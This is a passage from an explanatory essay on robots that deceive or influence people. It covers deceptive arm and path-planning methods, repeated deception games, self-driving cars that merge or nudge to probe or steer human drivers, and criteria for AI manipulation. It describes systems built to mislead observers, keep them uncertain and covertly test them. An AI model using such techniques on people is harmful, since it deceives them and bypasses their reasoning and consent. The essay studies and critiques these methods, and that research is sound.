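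Seven players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Two of the others thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way. One said it needed to stretch. Earlier experiments with cheating robots also found that people tend to attribute the behaviour to error unless the cheating is obvious. A person may therefore be misled about the robot's goal and, even after learning the truth, never suspect that the robot planned the deception.

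After the deceptive round, players rated the robot significantly higher as an adversary ($p < .001$) and trusted it significantly less ($p < .01$). They also found it more engaging ($p = .032$), but this was not significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. Ratings of its intelligence rose by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, which was not significant, although the paper's discussion lists it as significant. No comparison group played a third round against an honest robot, so some of the change might have come from playing the real game or losing it.

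One player's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had followed the rules but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. The players disagreed about whether trust should depend on what a robot has done or on what it can do.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) found a similar pattern in a playful setting. It compared straightforward robot handovers with ones modelled on Turkish ice cream sellers, who tease customers by repeatedly pulling the cone away. People enjoyed the deceptive handovers more and thought the robot more competent, but they trusted it less, felt less safe and rated their own competence lower. The length of the teasing made little difference to these effects. Deception seems to reduce trust even when there is no opponent or prize.

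### Why build a deceptive robot?

Dragan and colleagues write that deceptive motion has obvious military uses, but most of their reasons for studying it concern other settings. Deception makes games against a robot more engaging, and an opponent in squash, soccer or rugby needs it. A therapy robot might trick a patient into exerting more force. They also argue that a robot that can calculate deception can avoid deceiving by accident. Suppose a robot arm has to swing left around a vase to reach the right-hand of two bottles. The robot can use the same formula to predict that a person watching will expect it to take the left-hand bottle, and then choose another route or signal its goal another way.

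I find this last reason the most persuasive because it holds even if nobody wants a deceptive robot. But it depends on an accurate observer model, and people's responses to the ambiguous path show that the model is sometimes wrong.

Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that their results on trust echo ethical concerns that other researchers had raised. They reply that deception is part of human nature, and that even the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person, is about deception. This doesn't address those concerns. A judge in a Turing test, or someone who agrees to play a bluffing game, knows that a machine may be trying to fool them, but a patient in therapy may not. People who deceive each other may also still not accept deception from a robot working beside them. Wagner and Arkin were more cautious, and called for public and professional discussion of whether regulations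 or guidelines should limit deceptive robots.

### Deceiving the same person again

A robot that always moves toward the wrong bottle first will soon stop fooling people, because with only two goals, anyone who notices the pattern can choose the other one. Dragan and colleagues therefore describe repeated deception as a game. In each round, the robot either tells the truth, by moving legibly toward its real goal, or lies, by exaggerating toward the decoy. The person either trusts the movement or assumes the opposite. The table gives the person's score, and the robot's score is the same number with the sign reversed.

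| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 1 | −1 |
| Person distrusts | −1 | 1 |

In this zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. If the robot lies with probability $q$, a person who always trusts it scores $(1-q)-q = 1-2q$ on average, and a person who always distrusts it scores $2q-1$. A robot that lies 70% of the time therefore gives a distrustful person an average of 0.4 per round. Both scores equal zero only at $q = 0.5$, so the robot's best strategy is to lie at random half the time, which leaves the person no pattern to exploit.

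The seventh study tested this with a moving dot in six different scenes. Each person saw the dot use one of three strategies: always exaggerate, always stay ambiguous, or lie first and then use the mixed strategy. People guessed the dot's goal halfway through each movement and then saw where it went. The researchers recruited 60 people and kept the answers of 51, about 17 per strategy.

In the first round, the exaggerated path fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40% of people. By the sixth round, exaggeration had lost much of its effect, and ambiguity was significantly more deceptive ($p < .01$). Over all six rounds, though, the two did not differ significantly, and the mixed strategy caused more wrong guesses than either ($p < .001$ against ambiguity).

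If people had played the game well, the mixed strategy should have had no lasting advantage over ambiguity, since both would leave them guessing. It did better because people kept trusting the dot's movements, and seeing accurate ones in some rounds seems to have sustained that trust. The sequence also helped, because the movements were misleading in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6. Anyone who trusted them every time would have been wrong in two-thirds of the rounds. Dragan and colleagues expected the advantage to disappear over a much longer series.

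*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021) tested a simulated robot with 60 people over 20 rounds. The robot chose among exaggerating, switching, ambiguous and direct paths, sometimes adding a last-moment turn to the other target. It chose at random for half the participants, and for the other half it became less likely to choose a strategy after using it. People moved a slider toward the target they expected, so the researchers could measure their error throughout each movement instead of at a single point.

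After the first four rounds, the adaptive robot caused significantly larger errors than the random one. Its average error stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is what a person would score by leaving the slider in the middle. The robot had made its movements nearly useless as evidence, which is about as much as it could achieve in the zero-sum game against someone who is paying attention. It had not kept people believing the wrong thing. People who faced the adaptive robot rated it 6.1 out of 7 for entertainment and 2.2 for trust, and all of them thought its behaviour was intentional.

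### From arm movements to routes

Deception also matters for routes through a city or a building, where the observer may want to intercept the traveller. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking an important person to one of five destinations while an assassin's controller tries to work out which one. They represent the map as a network of locations and use an observer much like Dragan's. Because this observer's belief depends only on the traveller's current location, a planner can calculate it for every location in advance and map the results.

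On this map, a step is truthful if the real goal looks more likely than any other, and deceptive otherwise. Every path eventually becomes truthful and stays that way. Masters and Sardina call the last location before this happens the "last deceptive point", and they want it to be as close as possible to the real goal. They measure progress by how much of the shortest trip the traveller has completed rather than by how long she has been moving, because she could circle a decoy for hours without getting closer to the real goal.

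In the example with the hand, the decoy path through $(-1,1)$ stops being deceptive at $(0,2.5)$, 1.80 units from $B$. The ambiguous path stays deceptive until $(0,3)$, 1.41 units from $B$. If the hand goes to $A$ and then straight across to $B$, the path stays deceptive until the hand is 1 unit from $B$, but it is 48% longer than the direct path. No path can stay deceptive any closer to $B$, because every point within 1 unit of $B$ is closer to $B$ than to $A$. Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability.

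Their measure ranks the ambiguous path above the decoy path through $(-1,1)$, even though the decoy path gives the true goal a lower average probability over the heights in the table. Which ranking is more useful depends on what the observer needs. An assassin who needs ten minutes to get into position cares how early she can be sure of the goal, while someone who must guess at a random moment cares about the average probability.

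Masters and Sardina's method suggests a simple approach, which is to visit a decoy before going to the real goal. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) compares this approach and Dragan's with a new planner. Dragan's planner improves the direct path by small changes, so it can miss a better route on the far side of an obstacle. The new planner instead uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method. It chooses how often, on average, the traveller should take each action at each location, and finds the most deceptive plan overall for the observer it assumes.

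Savas and colleagues tested the planners on 320 people with a small grid map that had two goals and several obstacles. Their planner caused wrong guesses about twice as often as Dragan's and ten times as often as the shortest path, and going to the decoy first also worked well. On a second map with four goals, 240 people saw paths from the same three deceptive planners. There the decoy-first planner did significantly worse, because its decoy lay close to the true goal and the route to it was the shortest path. Savas and colleagues' planner did not differ significantly from Dragan's in how often people's first guess was wrong. It did better only when people also made a second guess, which was more often right with the other planners. These results favour a global search where obstacles matter, but they don't show that it always fools people better.

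Savas and colleagues also let the planner specify how efficient the observer expects the traveller to be. If she expects a lot of wandering, she learns little from a detour. For instance, dividing every distance in the hand example by 4 raises $P(B)$ at $(-1,1)$ from 0.35 to 0.46, so the decoy path barely misleads her. When their planner assumes an observer like this, it takes the shortest route instead of a deceptive one.

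Deception also takes extra time, so a tight time limit can prevent it. Savas and colleagues tested their planner on a map of Manhattan with realistic traffic, requiring an 80% chance of reaching the goal within a set time. The planner chose a direct route when the limit was 30 minutes, but when it was 40 minutes, the route first crossed to the other side of the road network toward a decoy.

### Observers who learn, and observers who disagree

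These planners assume that the observer never changes how she reasons, and that assumption remains common. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends the approach to several travellers who replan as they go, but still models the observer as passively expecting the best path. The repeated games with people suggest that the assumption is unrealistic for more than a few encounters.

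In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the observer is a neural network that sees about half of each path, guesses the goal, and then learns from the full path and the true goal. Over 400 simulated trips, the goal of a planner with a fixed deceptive style became steadily easier to guess. A planner that adjusted after every trip also fell behind, because each adjustment responded to an earlier version of the observer.

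Cao and colleagues' planner also adjusts after each trip, but it learns a starting strategy that will still work after the observer's next updates. Throughout, it kept the observer's estimated probability of the true goal lower than the other planners did, though its paths were slightly longer. In another test, simulated pirates chased the traveller toward whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every kind of traveller more often as the observer gained experience, but the rate rose most slowly for the new planner. No people took part in the tests. A person might notice after three trips what the network needed dozens to learn, or might be fooled by movements that would not fool the network.

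A robot may also have friendly and hostile observers at once. A delivery robot, for example, might need to show staff where it is going but hide this from a thief. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) gives each observer a region she can see and a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies. The planner adds up legibility for friends and its opposite for enemies, using Dragan's formulas for both. The robot can mislead an enemy with a decoy or stay out of her sight.

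The planner works best when the observers see different things. In one simulated scene, the robot passed through the area the friend could see and went around the area the enemy could see. The friend's legibility score rose from 0.44 on the straight path to 0.54, and the enemy saw nothing. When one observer's area lay inside the other's, the planner had to compromise. When the friend counted four times as much as the enemy, the friend's score fell from 0.43 on the straight path to 0.39. With the weights reversed, the friend's score fell from 0.44 to 0.37. If two observers see the same movement and reason about it in the same way, they reach the same conclusion, so the robot's movement can't inform one without informing the other.

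## How does a self-driving car plan to change what a human driver does?

A deceptive robot arm changes what a person believes, but some machines need a person to do something, such as make room for them. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Dragan built a planner for such a machine. Suppose a self-driving car needs a three-second gap to move into the next lane, where the cars are two seconds apart. If it predicts where every car will go and plans to keep clear of them, it may wait until the traffic thins out. A human driver would start to move over and count on someone slowing down.

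Sadigh and colleagues argued that treating drivers as moving obstacles makes a car defensive and hard for others to read. In their lane-change example, such a car merges behind the driver next to it, while a car that predicts her reaction merges in front. The problem persists. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) note that Waymo now advertises 400,000 driverless trips a week, yet self-driving cars sometimes fail to yield when they should and sometimes fail to go when someone yields to them.

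### Learning what a driver wants

The car assumes that the driver will make the best response to its plan, so it needs her reward function. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn one from people's driving in a simulator. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a function that rewards the driver for keeping up a good speed and penalises her for leaving the road, straying from the middle of her lane, using the controls too hard or coming close to another car. The penalty for closeness rises gradually as she approaches another car and peaks at that car's centre.

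The learning method fits a weight to each ingredient. The other cars in the simulator were autonomous and followed routes computed in advance, so they did not react to the human drivers. This suits a model in which the driver responds to a fixed plan, but it leaves out how two people negotiate when they want the same gap.

### Following the effect through the driver

The driver's best response $\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)$ is different for every plan $\mathbf{u}_R$, so the car has to solve her problem inside its own. Steering and acceleration can take any value, which means it can't try every plan. It starts with one plan and improves it in small steps, using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change on its reward:

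$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The first term is what the car would gain if the driver did not react, and the second is what it gains because she does. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle has only the first term.

To calculate the second term, the car needs to know how her best response shifts when its plan changes slightly. At her best response, no small change in her own driving would improve her reward, so the derivative $\partial R_H/\partial \mathbf{u}_H$ is zero. It must still be zero after the car adjusts its plan and she adjusts hers. Differentiating this condition gives

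$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

Once the car has found her best response to one plan, this formula tells it how she would respond to slightly different plans.

Suppose the car moves $m$ metres toward the driver's lane and she slows by $b$ metres per second. She loses $b^2$ points for slowing down and $(m-b)^2$ for feeling crowded. The formula gives ½, so she slows by half a metre per second for every metre the car moves over. The car gains 2 points per metre and loses $2(m-b)^2$ for crowding her. The table shows the gradient of the car's score at three positions.

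| Distance moved, $m$ | Driver slows by, $b$ | Gain if she didn't react further | Gain from her reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

A planner that ignored any further reaction from the human driver would stop at one metre, because the added penalty for moving closer would equal the added benefit. The influence-aware planner continues to two metres because it predicts that she will slow down more.

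The robot car plans only a short time ahead, starts to carry out the plan, then checks where both cars are and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Frequent replanning matters because the human driver may brake late or not at all. If she doesn't brake, her car is closer than predicted when the next plan starts, and the planner's collision penalty can make the robot car return to its own lane. But replanning doesn't correct the robot car's model of the driver, so it will keep predicting that she'll brake unless it also updates that model.

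### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

The self-driving car merged in front of the human driver to slow her down or to reach its own goal faster. To make her change lanes, it blocked two lanes so that she moved into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get her to go first.

The driver's reward function explains why the planner found these manoeuvres. If a car blocks the two nearest lanes, staying in either of them slows her down or brings her too close to it, so the third lane becomes her best response. When the car backs away from the intersection, the closeness penalty along her path falls, and driving on becomes more rewarding than waiting.

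The researchers did not program any of these movements, but they did choose some of the effects, such as making a driver go first. The planner calculated that reversing would have that effect. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the car as able to target a specific result, such as getting a person to switch lanes.

When people drove the other car, Sadigh and colleagues found that the planner could change their driving as intended. This supports the method but is weaker evidence that the driver model is right, because most people will brake for a car that cuts in front of them, whatever else they want. In the 2018 paper, planning that accounted for the driver's reactions was also more efficient than treating her as a moving obstacle.

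### Testing a driver to learn about her

A car that models every driver with the same reward function cannot distinguish a driver who will make room from one who is looking at her phone. Watching them may not be enough, because both may drive the same way in steady traffic. Sadigh and colleagues therefore let the car take information-gathering actions, which it chooses for what the driver's reaction will reveal about her.

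After each reaction, the car updates its belief $b$ about which type of driver she is. Its uncertainty is the entropy of that belief:

$$\mathcal{H}(b)=-\sum_{\theta_H} b(\theta_H)\log_2 b(\theta_H)$$

Two equally likely types give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. At each step $t$, the car's reward is the reduction in entropy plus a term for its ordinary goals:

$$r_R=\mathcal{H}(b_t)-\mathcal{H}(b_{t+1})+\lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

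The goal term includes avoiding collisions, and the researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ by experiment.

Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that a driver is attentive. If the car nudges toward her lane, she will brake 90% of the time if she is attentive and 20% of the time if she is distracted.

| | She brakes | She doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 55% | 45% |
| Car's new belief that she is attentive | 82% | 11% |
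| Remaining uncertainty | 0.68 bits | 0.50 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is $0.55\times0.68+0.45\times0.50\approx0.60$ bits, so the expected information gain is about 0.40 bits. If the car stays in its lane, perhaps 10% of attentive drivers and 5% of distracted ones slow down anyway, so watching the driver's response provides less than 0.01 bits.

The value of a nudge falls as the car learns about the driver. Once the car is 95% sure that the driver is attentive, the same nudge is worth only about 0.09 bits of information, and the car's ordinary goals have more influence on what it does next.

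The actual planner simplifies the calculation by assuming that each type of driver makes her exact best response. In the example, it would consider only an attentive driver who brakes and a distracted one who doesn't, and would calculate a gain of 0.41 bits. The simplification makes little difference here, but it could matter more if drivers of the same type reacted very differently from one another.

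### Can the car tell who is paying attention?

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner in three situations. On a highway, the car could nudge into the driver's lane or brake in front of her, and at an intersection it could inch forward. They compared the planner with a passive version that avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver did.

To model a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned reward function. This treats inattention as a weaker preference for avoiding crashes. A driver looking at her phone wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone, but she doesn't know that the car is moving over. If she looks up, she will probably react at once, while the modeled driver will keep accepting the risk.

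The first tests used simulated drivers who followed these reward functions exactly. The active car estimated the driver's attentiveness more accurately in every case, while the passive car sometimes classified a distracted driver as attentive or vice versa.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each encountered the active and the passive car, both while paying attention and while playing a game on a phone. Averaged over the two cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's estimates were higher than the passive car's for attentive drivers and lower for distracted ones, and both differences were significant ($p < .0001$).

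The car also changed its behaviour as it learned about the driver. If she was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply in front of her, or stopped at the intersection and backed up to make space.

These results show that a driver's reaction to a nudge can distinguish between two very different kinds of driver. The tiny $p$-values are weaker evidence about drivers in general, because all the data came from eight young people. Someone half listening to a passenger would also be harder to classify than the participants, who were either watching the road or playing a game. Sadigh and colleagues add that testing a driver might change how she drives, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive, and that they had not asked whether people would accept being tested.

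*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that active estimation also made the car more efficient. It extends the method from estimating a driver's style to estimating their intentions.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, give an example in which testing a driver's reactions changes the self-driving car's decision. A simulated driver wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is following a self-driving car that started at 20. If the car only watches her, it cannot easily tell whether she likes this speed or can't get past. After 50 seconds, it estimates that she wants to travel at 19.86 metres per second, whereas a car that spends half its time testing her reactions estimates 23.56.

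The researchers suggest a cutoff of 23 metres per second, above which the car should move the driver into the faster lane. The car does this by slowing down in front of her near a suitable gap, so that she changes lanes. With that cutoff, the watching car would leave her where she is and the testing car would move her. The study used no human drivers, and the simulated driver's preferences stayed the same throughout.

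### When the driver does not know the plan

This planning depends on how well the car predicts what the driver will do. The 2016 model assumes that she knows the car's plan, but a real driver who sees a car drifting toward her has to guess whether it is merging, avoiding a pothole or being driven carelessly.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) start from a general model in which the person sees only the robot's past actions and may change how she responds over time. To recover the 2016 planner from this model, they have to assume that she sees the robot's next actions and that her way of responding stays fixed.

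Researchers have rarely checked such driver models against ordinary driving, according to *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021). The study tested a driver model copied from an existing planner and learned by inverse reinforcement learning. Only 40% of the model's predictions got the driver's tactical behaviour right, and its finer control of the car didn't match human driving either. The study tested only one model, so it doesn't rule out the approach, but it shows that a planner can work in a simple simulator with a driver model that predicts poorly on the road.

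It is also unclear how well one model of human driving can represent everybody. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people drove in a simulator among automated trucks. The way they followed the vehicle ahead varied far more from driver to driver than with the type of vehicle. This is a reason to estimate each driver's preferences on the road, as the information-gathering planner does, rather than rely on an average.

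Broaddus and colleagues model the driver from data rather than assuming that she is optimal or knows the plan. The data came from 50 New Yorkers who drove in virtual reality through an intersection with yield signs, where they met a self-driving car. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. For each combination of car and situation, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the driver's acceleration from both cars' positions over three seconds, allowing her half a second to react.

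In 19 of the 31 groups analysed, the formulas showed the expected pattern, in which the driver brakes, waits for the other car to cross and then accelerates. But the driver's response depended on the kind of car. In one situation where the self-driving car entered first, people braked near the yielding and human-trained cars but accelerated near the car that never yielded. They may have expected it to keep going, or its faster crossing may have left them a clearer road. Some of these formulas are also based on few encounters, at most eight for the yielding car in this situation.

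Broaddus and colleagues' formulas require only information the driver could have seen, but they describe reactions to cars with fixed driving patterns. A planner that used them to search for new ways to influence drivers could easily choose a movement that nobody in the study had encountered.

### When the driver pushes back

A driver who doesn't want a car in front of her can speed up and close the gap. The 2016 model leaves out such attempts to make the car back off, so if she and the car try to influence each other at the same time, the car may predict that she will brake while she expects it to.

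Sagheb and colleagues simulated a driver who began by responding to the car, but started to plan as the leader if the car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, she went back to responding. Over 100 encounters, a car with the 2016-style model had significantly more collisions than one that allowed for these changes ($p < .001$). The researchers wrote the driver's rule, so the result shows how the older planner can fail, but not how often it would.

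*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) also lets the driver change roles, and gives her a belief about the car's role. A leader goes ahead, expecting the other driver to yield. A follower chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which usually means yielding. The driver updates her belief with Bayes' rule as she watches the car, and tends to take the opposite role to the one she thinks it has.

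Suppose she starts out thinking the car is equally likely to be a leader or a follower. It then accelerates in a way that is four times as likely from a leader as from a follower, so her belief that it is a leader rises to 80%. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that following is the right role for her also rises to 80%, although she may take a while to switch.

The car can plan for this change of mind. It considers both roles the driver might have now and both she might have a moment later, which gives four possible futures. It then chooses the movement with the best average result, provided the risk of a collision stays below a set limit. In simulations of an intersection, the car could get the driver to let it go first.

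This planner is closer to Dragan's deceptive arm than the 2016 car was, because the driver's belief that the car won't yield can be false. The car may be ready to brake if its bluff fails. Each time the car replans, the model resets the driver's belief about the car's role to even odds, as if she had forgotten what the car just did. He and colleagues point out that a real driver could carry her belief forward.

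### Influence that wears off

People who meet the same car every day have time to learn how it behaves. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a 2016-style planner in 36 encounters on a simulated highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car earned more reward the more it slowed the human driver, who earned points for making progress and not crashing. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and another 45 watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or try to pass.

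The car's influence faded over time. By the end, the people online chose to pass significantly more often than at the start ($p < .001$), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The drivers with steering wheels also got significantly farther in their last encounters than in their first ($p < .001$). Better general driving skill probably doesn't explain the drivers' improvement, because they had practised without the car until they consistently reached expert scores.

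Sagheb and colleagues then built a planner that tracks two things it cannot observe directly. One is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The other is her rule for changing strategy, such as becoming aggressive after several merges. The planner accounts for how its next action will affect both, so it may give up an easy merge now to avoid teaching her to resist later.

Twenty people drove with three versions of the car, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The first used the 2016-style planner, the second added random noise to that planner's actions, and the third used the new planner. All three influenced drivers at first, but only the third continued to influence them. People made significantly less progress with it than with either of the others ($p < .001$). It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as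 the noisy car on the highway.

Drivers found the new car harder to predict and felt that they had to change their own driving more. Unpredictability alone doesn't seem to explain why the car kept its influence, since random noise did not preserve the older planner's influence. But Sadigh and colleagues had wanted to replace cars that were hard to read, so the result reverses one of their original aims.

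A simplified version of the method, tested with a drone, explicitly rewards the robot for keeping a person uncertain about its goal. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone crossed their path. The drone's reward included a bonus for the entropy of the person's belief about what it was trying to achieve. The car in the information-gathering study was instead rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver.

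In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding only when the person was very close. Over 25 crossings with each person, it spent significantly less time backing up than a drone with the older planner ($p < .001$). The researchers did not measure what people believed about the drone, so people's uncertainty about it may not be the reason. It may have backed up less partly because it sometimes waited longer before yielding.

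### From one driver to a road network

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a fleet of self-driving cars could reduce congestion by changing travel times on each road. The planner depends on human drivers adapting their routes to these times.

Suppose two roads connect the same towns. The short one takes 10 minutes plus another minute for every 100 cars on it, and the long one always takes 20 minutes. If 1,200 drivers each choose the quicker road, 1,000 of them take the short one, and both roads take 20 minutes. If 500 of the cars are instead autonomous and all take the long road, the other 700 drivers use the short road and arrive in 17 minutes, while the passengers in the autonomous cars still take 20 minutes.

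Any one of those passengers would save about three minutes by switching to the short road, so the arrangement works only if they are somewhat altruistic or get a reward. Sadigh and her co-workers designed a pricing scheme in which a ride service learns how its customers trade money against delay, then offers them different prices for different routes. They also trained a system to adjust the routes of autonomous cars as human drivers react to the changing traffic.

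In one set of traffic simulations, altruistic routing cut average delay by a factor of four. That figure compares the best outcome with altruistic cars to the worst outcome when everyone chooses routes selfishly, so a road network that already works fairly well would gain less.

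## When does influencing a person become manipulating them?

The merging car, the testing car and the deceptive arm all influence people by Sagheb and colleagues' definition. A robot influences someone if its behaviour earns it more reward than some starting behaviour would have, and the person acts differently because of it. This covers both a car that slows a speeding driver to a safe speed and one that bullies a careful driver. Calling either car manipulative is usually a criticism, and there is no agreement on what justifies it.

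### Four criteria and a rival account

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises earlier definitions of manipulation around four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It mainly concerns recommender systems and language models that might learn to manipulate people without anyone designing them to, but the criteria also apply to robots.

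A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase the reward it gets in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram of the causes that lead from the system's actions to its reward, and seeing whether any route passes through a person's beliefs or behaviour. For a video service rewarded for watch time, one route passes through its viewers' habits. The service may still never act on this incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to discover it.

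Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about the system's mind. One proposal they describe, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The intent criterion is meant to exclude accidents, such as a system doing something covert and harmful once while trying random actions.

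Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if she is aware of it and agrees to it, and coercion if she is aware of it but doesn't agree. They cite a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it.

People disagree about whether manipulation must be intentional or covert. Some philosophers whom Carroll and colleagues discuss require a manipulator to intend the manipulation, while Marcia Baron requires only that he has an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. For machines, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could infer intent from what the designers or users wanted, or judge the system by its foreseeable effects, as the law does with negligence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI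 manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which it considers a useful but imperfect proxy.

Whether an influence is harmful is especially hard to settle. When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, partly because changing a default takes effort. The default could be a beneficial manipulation, or it could be harmful simply because it bypasses people's own deliberation.

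That second view is close to a rival account from philosophy, in which manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reason. This account can explain why a shop's countdown clock seems manipulative even when shoppers know what it is for. But graphic warnings about smoking also work through emotion and may tell people nothing new, and they don't clearly manipulate anyone. The word "subverts" matters too, because someone who trusts false evidence may still reason well from it.

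### Applying the criteria to four robots

| | Legible arm | Deceptive arm | Car that merges in front | Car that nudges to test a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Low | High | Usually low | High |
| Harm | Little or none | Depends on what the false belief costs her | Delay and some risk | Usually slight |
| Effect on her reasoning | Better evidence | Misleading evidence | Fewer good options | Misleading evidence |
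| Verdict | Communication | Manipulation, unless she agreed to a bluffing game | Pressure or coercion | Mild manipulation |

Incentive and intent don't distinguish these robots from one another, because each one scores possible movements by their predicted effect on a person and chooses the one that scores best. Carroll and colleagues find intent difficult to establish in systems such as language models, whose predictions about the world are hard to read, but in these robots, engineers wrote the prediction about the person into the planner.

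A person watching the legible arm may not notice that it is exaggerating its movement for her benefit. If someone explained this to her, she would still read the movement correctly, and her resulting belief would still be true. The same explanation would stop the deceptive arm from misleading her. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so the deceptive arm is manipulative under their account. It also subverts reason, because it gives misleading evidence to an observer who draws a sensible conclusion from it. It would no longer count as manipulative if she had agreed to play a game in which bluffing is allowed, since she would then know what sort of influence to expect.

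The merging car changes the driver's options without relying on a false belief. She can see the car, and braking is the right response even if she knows that the car predicted it. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. By that definition, the merge is coercive if she must brake or crash, but it is ordinary traffic pressure if she has time to slow gently or change lanes. The influence is more covert if the merge is really meant to slow her down, because she will probably assume that the car is just changing lanes.

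The nudging car is the hardest case. A driver who sees it drift toward her will probably think it is merging, when it may only be testing whether she is paying attention. If she knew this, she might not react, so the test works better when she doesn't know. But the harm is usually slight, and the information could prevent a crash. The planner also has no model of her beliefs, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of deception, which requires intending to make someone believe something false. I still call the nudge mild manipulation because it gets information from her by a method she hasn't agreed to and would probably misunderstand.

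### Does a merging car only do what human drivers do?

Drivers often edge into gaps and rely on someone else to brake, and we don't usually call them manipulators. Other drivers recognise the manoeuvre and can refuse to make room. This is a good defence of an ordinary merge, but it is weaker for a planner that can calculate how small a gap each driver will tolerate, and weaker still when thousands of cars use the same planner.

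In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) planned for many such cars at once. Autonomous cars can follow one another more closely than people can safely drive, so a road holds more traffic if the autonomous cars travel together. Under the plan, the autonomous cars first move to their assigned lanes. If a human driver is then behind one of them in a lane meant only for autonomous cars, that car slows down until the driver moves over.

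Suppose every car is 4 metres long and leaves a 30-metre gap, except that an autonomous car following another autonomous car leaves only 11 metres. If half the cars are autonomous and arrive in random order, a kilometre of lane holds about 34 cars. If the autonomous cars all travel together, it holds about 41. With these distances, the largest possible gain is about 20%, which the researchers estimate could halve the delay from congestion. They tested the method on a simulated two-lane road with 20 cars and no human participants.

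Lazar and colleagues write that a car optimising its reward can "implicitly manipulate" the actions of a human-driven car. The word seems to have its engineering sense here, as when a robot arm manipulates a block, because the passage goes on to explain how to compute the plan. But the method also raises the ethical question, because a driver stuck behind a slow car doesn't know that it has slowed down to make her leave the lane. If the traffic then flows better, she may benefit along with everyone else. As with the organ-donor default, people who focus on harm and people who focus on covertness could reach different verdicts.

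### Making the car count the driver's inconvenience

Dragan and her co-authors addressed the harm directly. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that cars planning around people's reactions had started to cut them off and push ahead at intersections. They therefore added a courtesy term to the car's cost function:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c\,\max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

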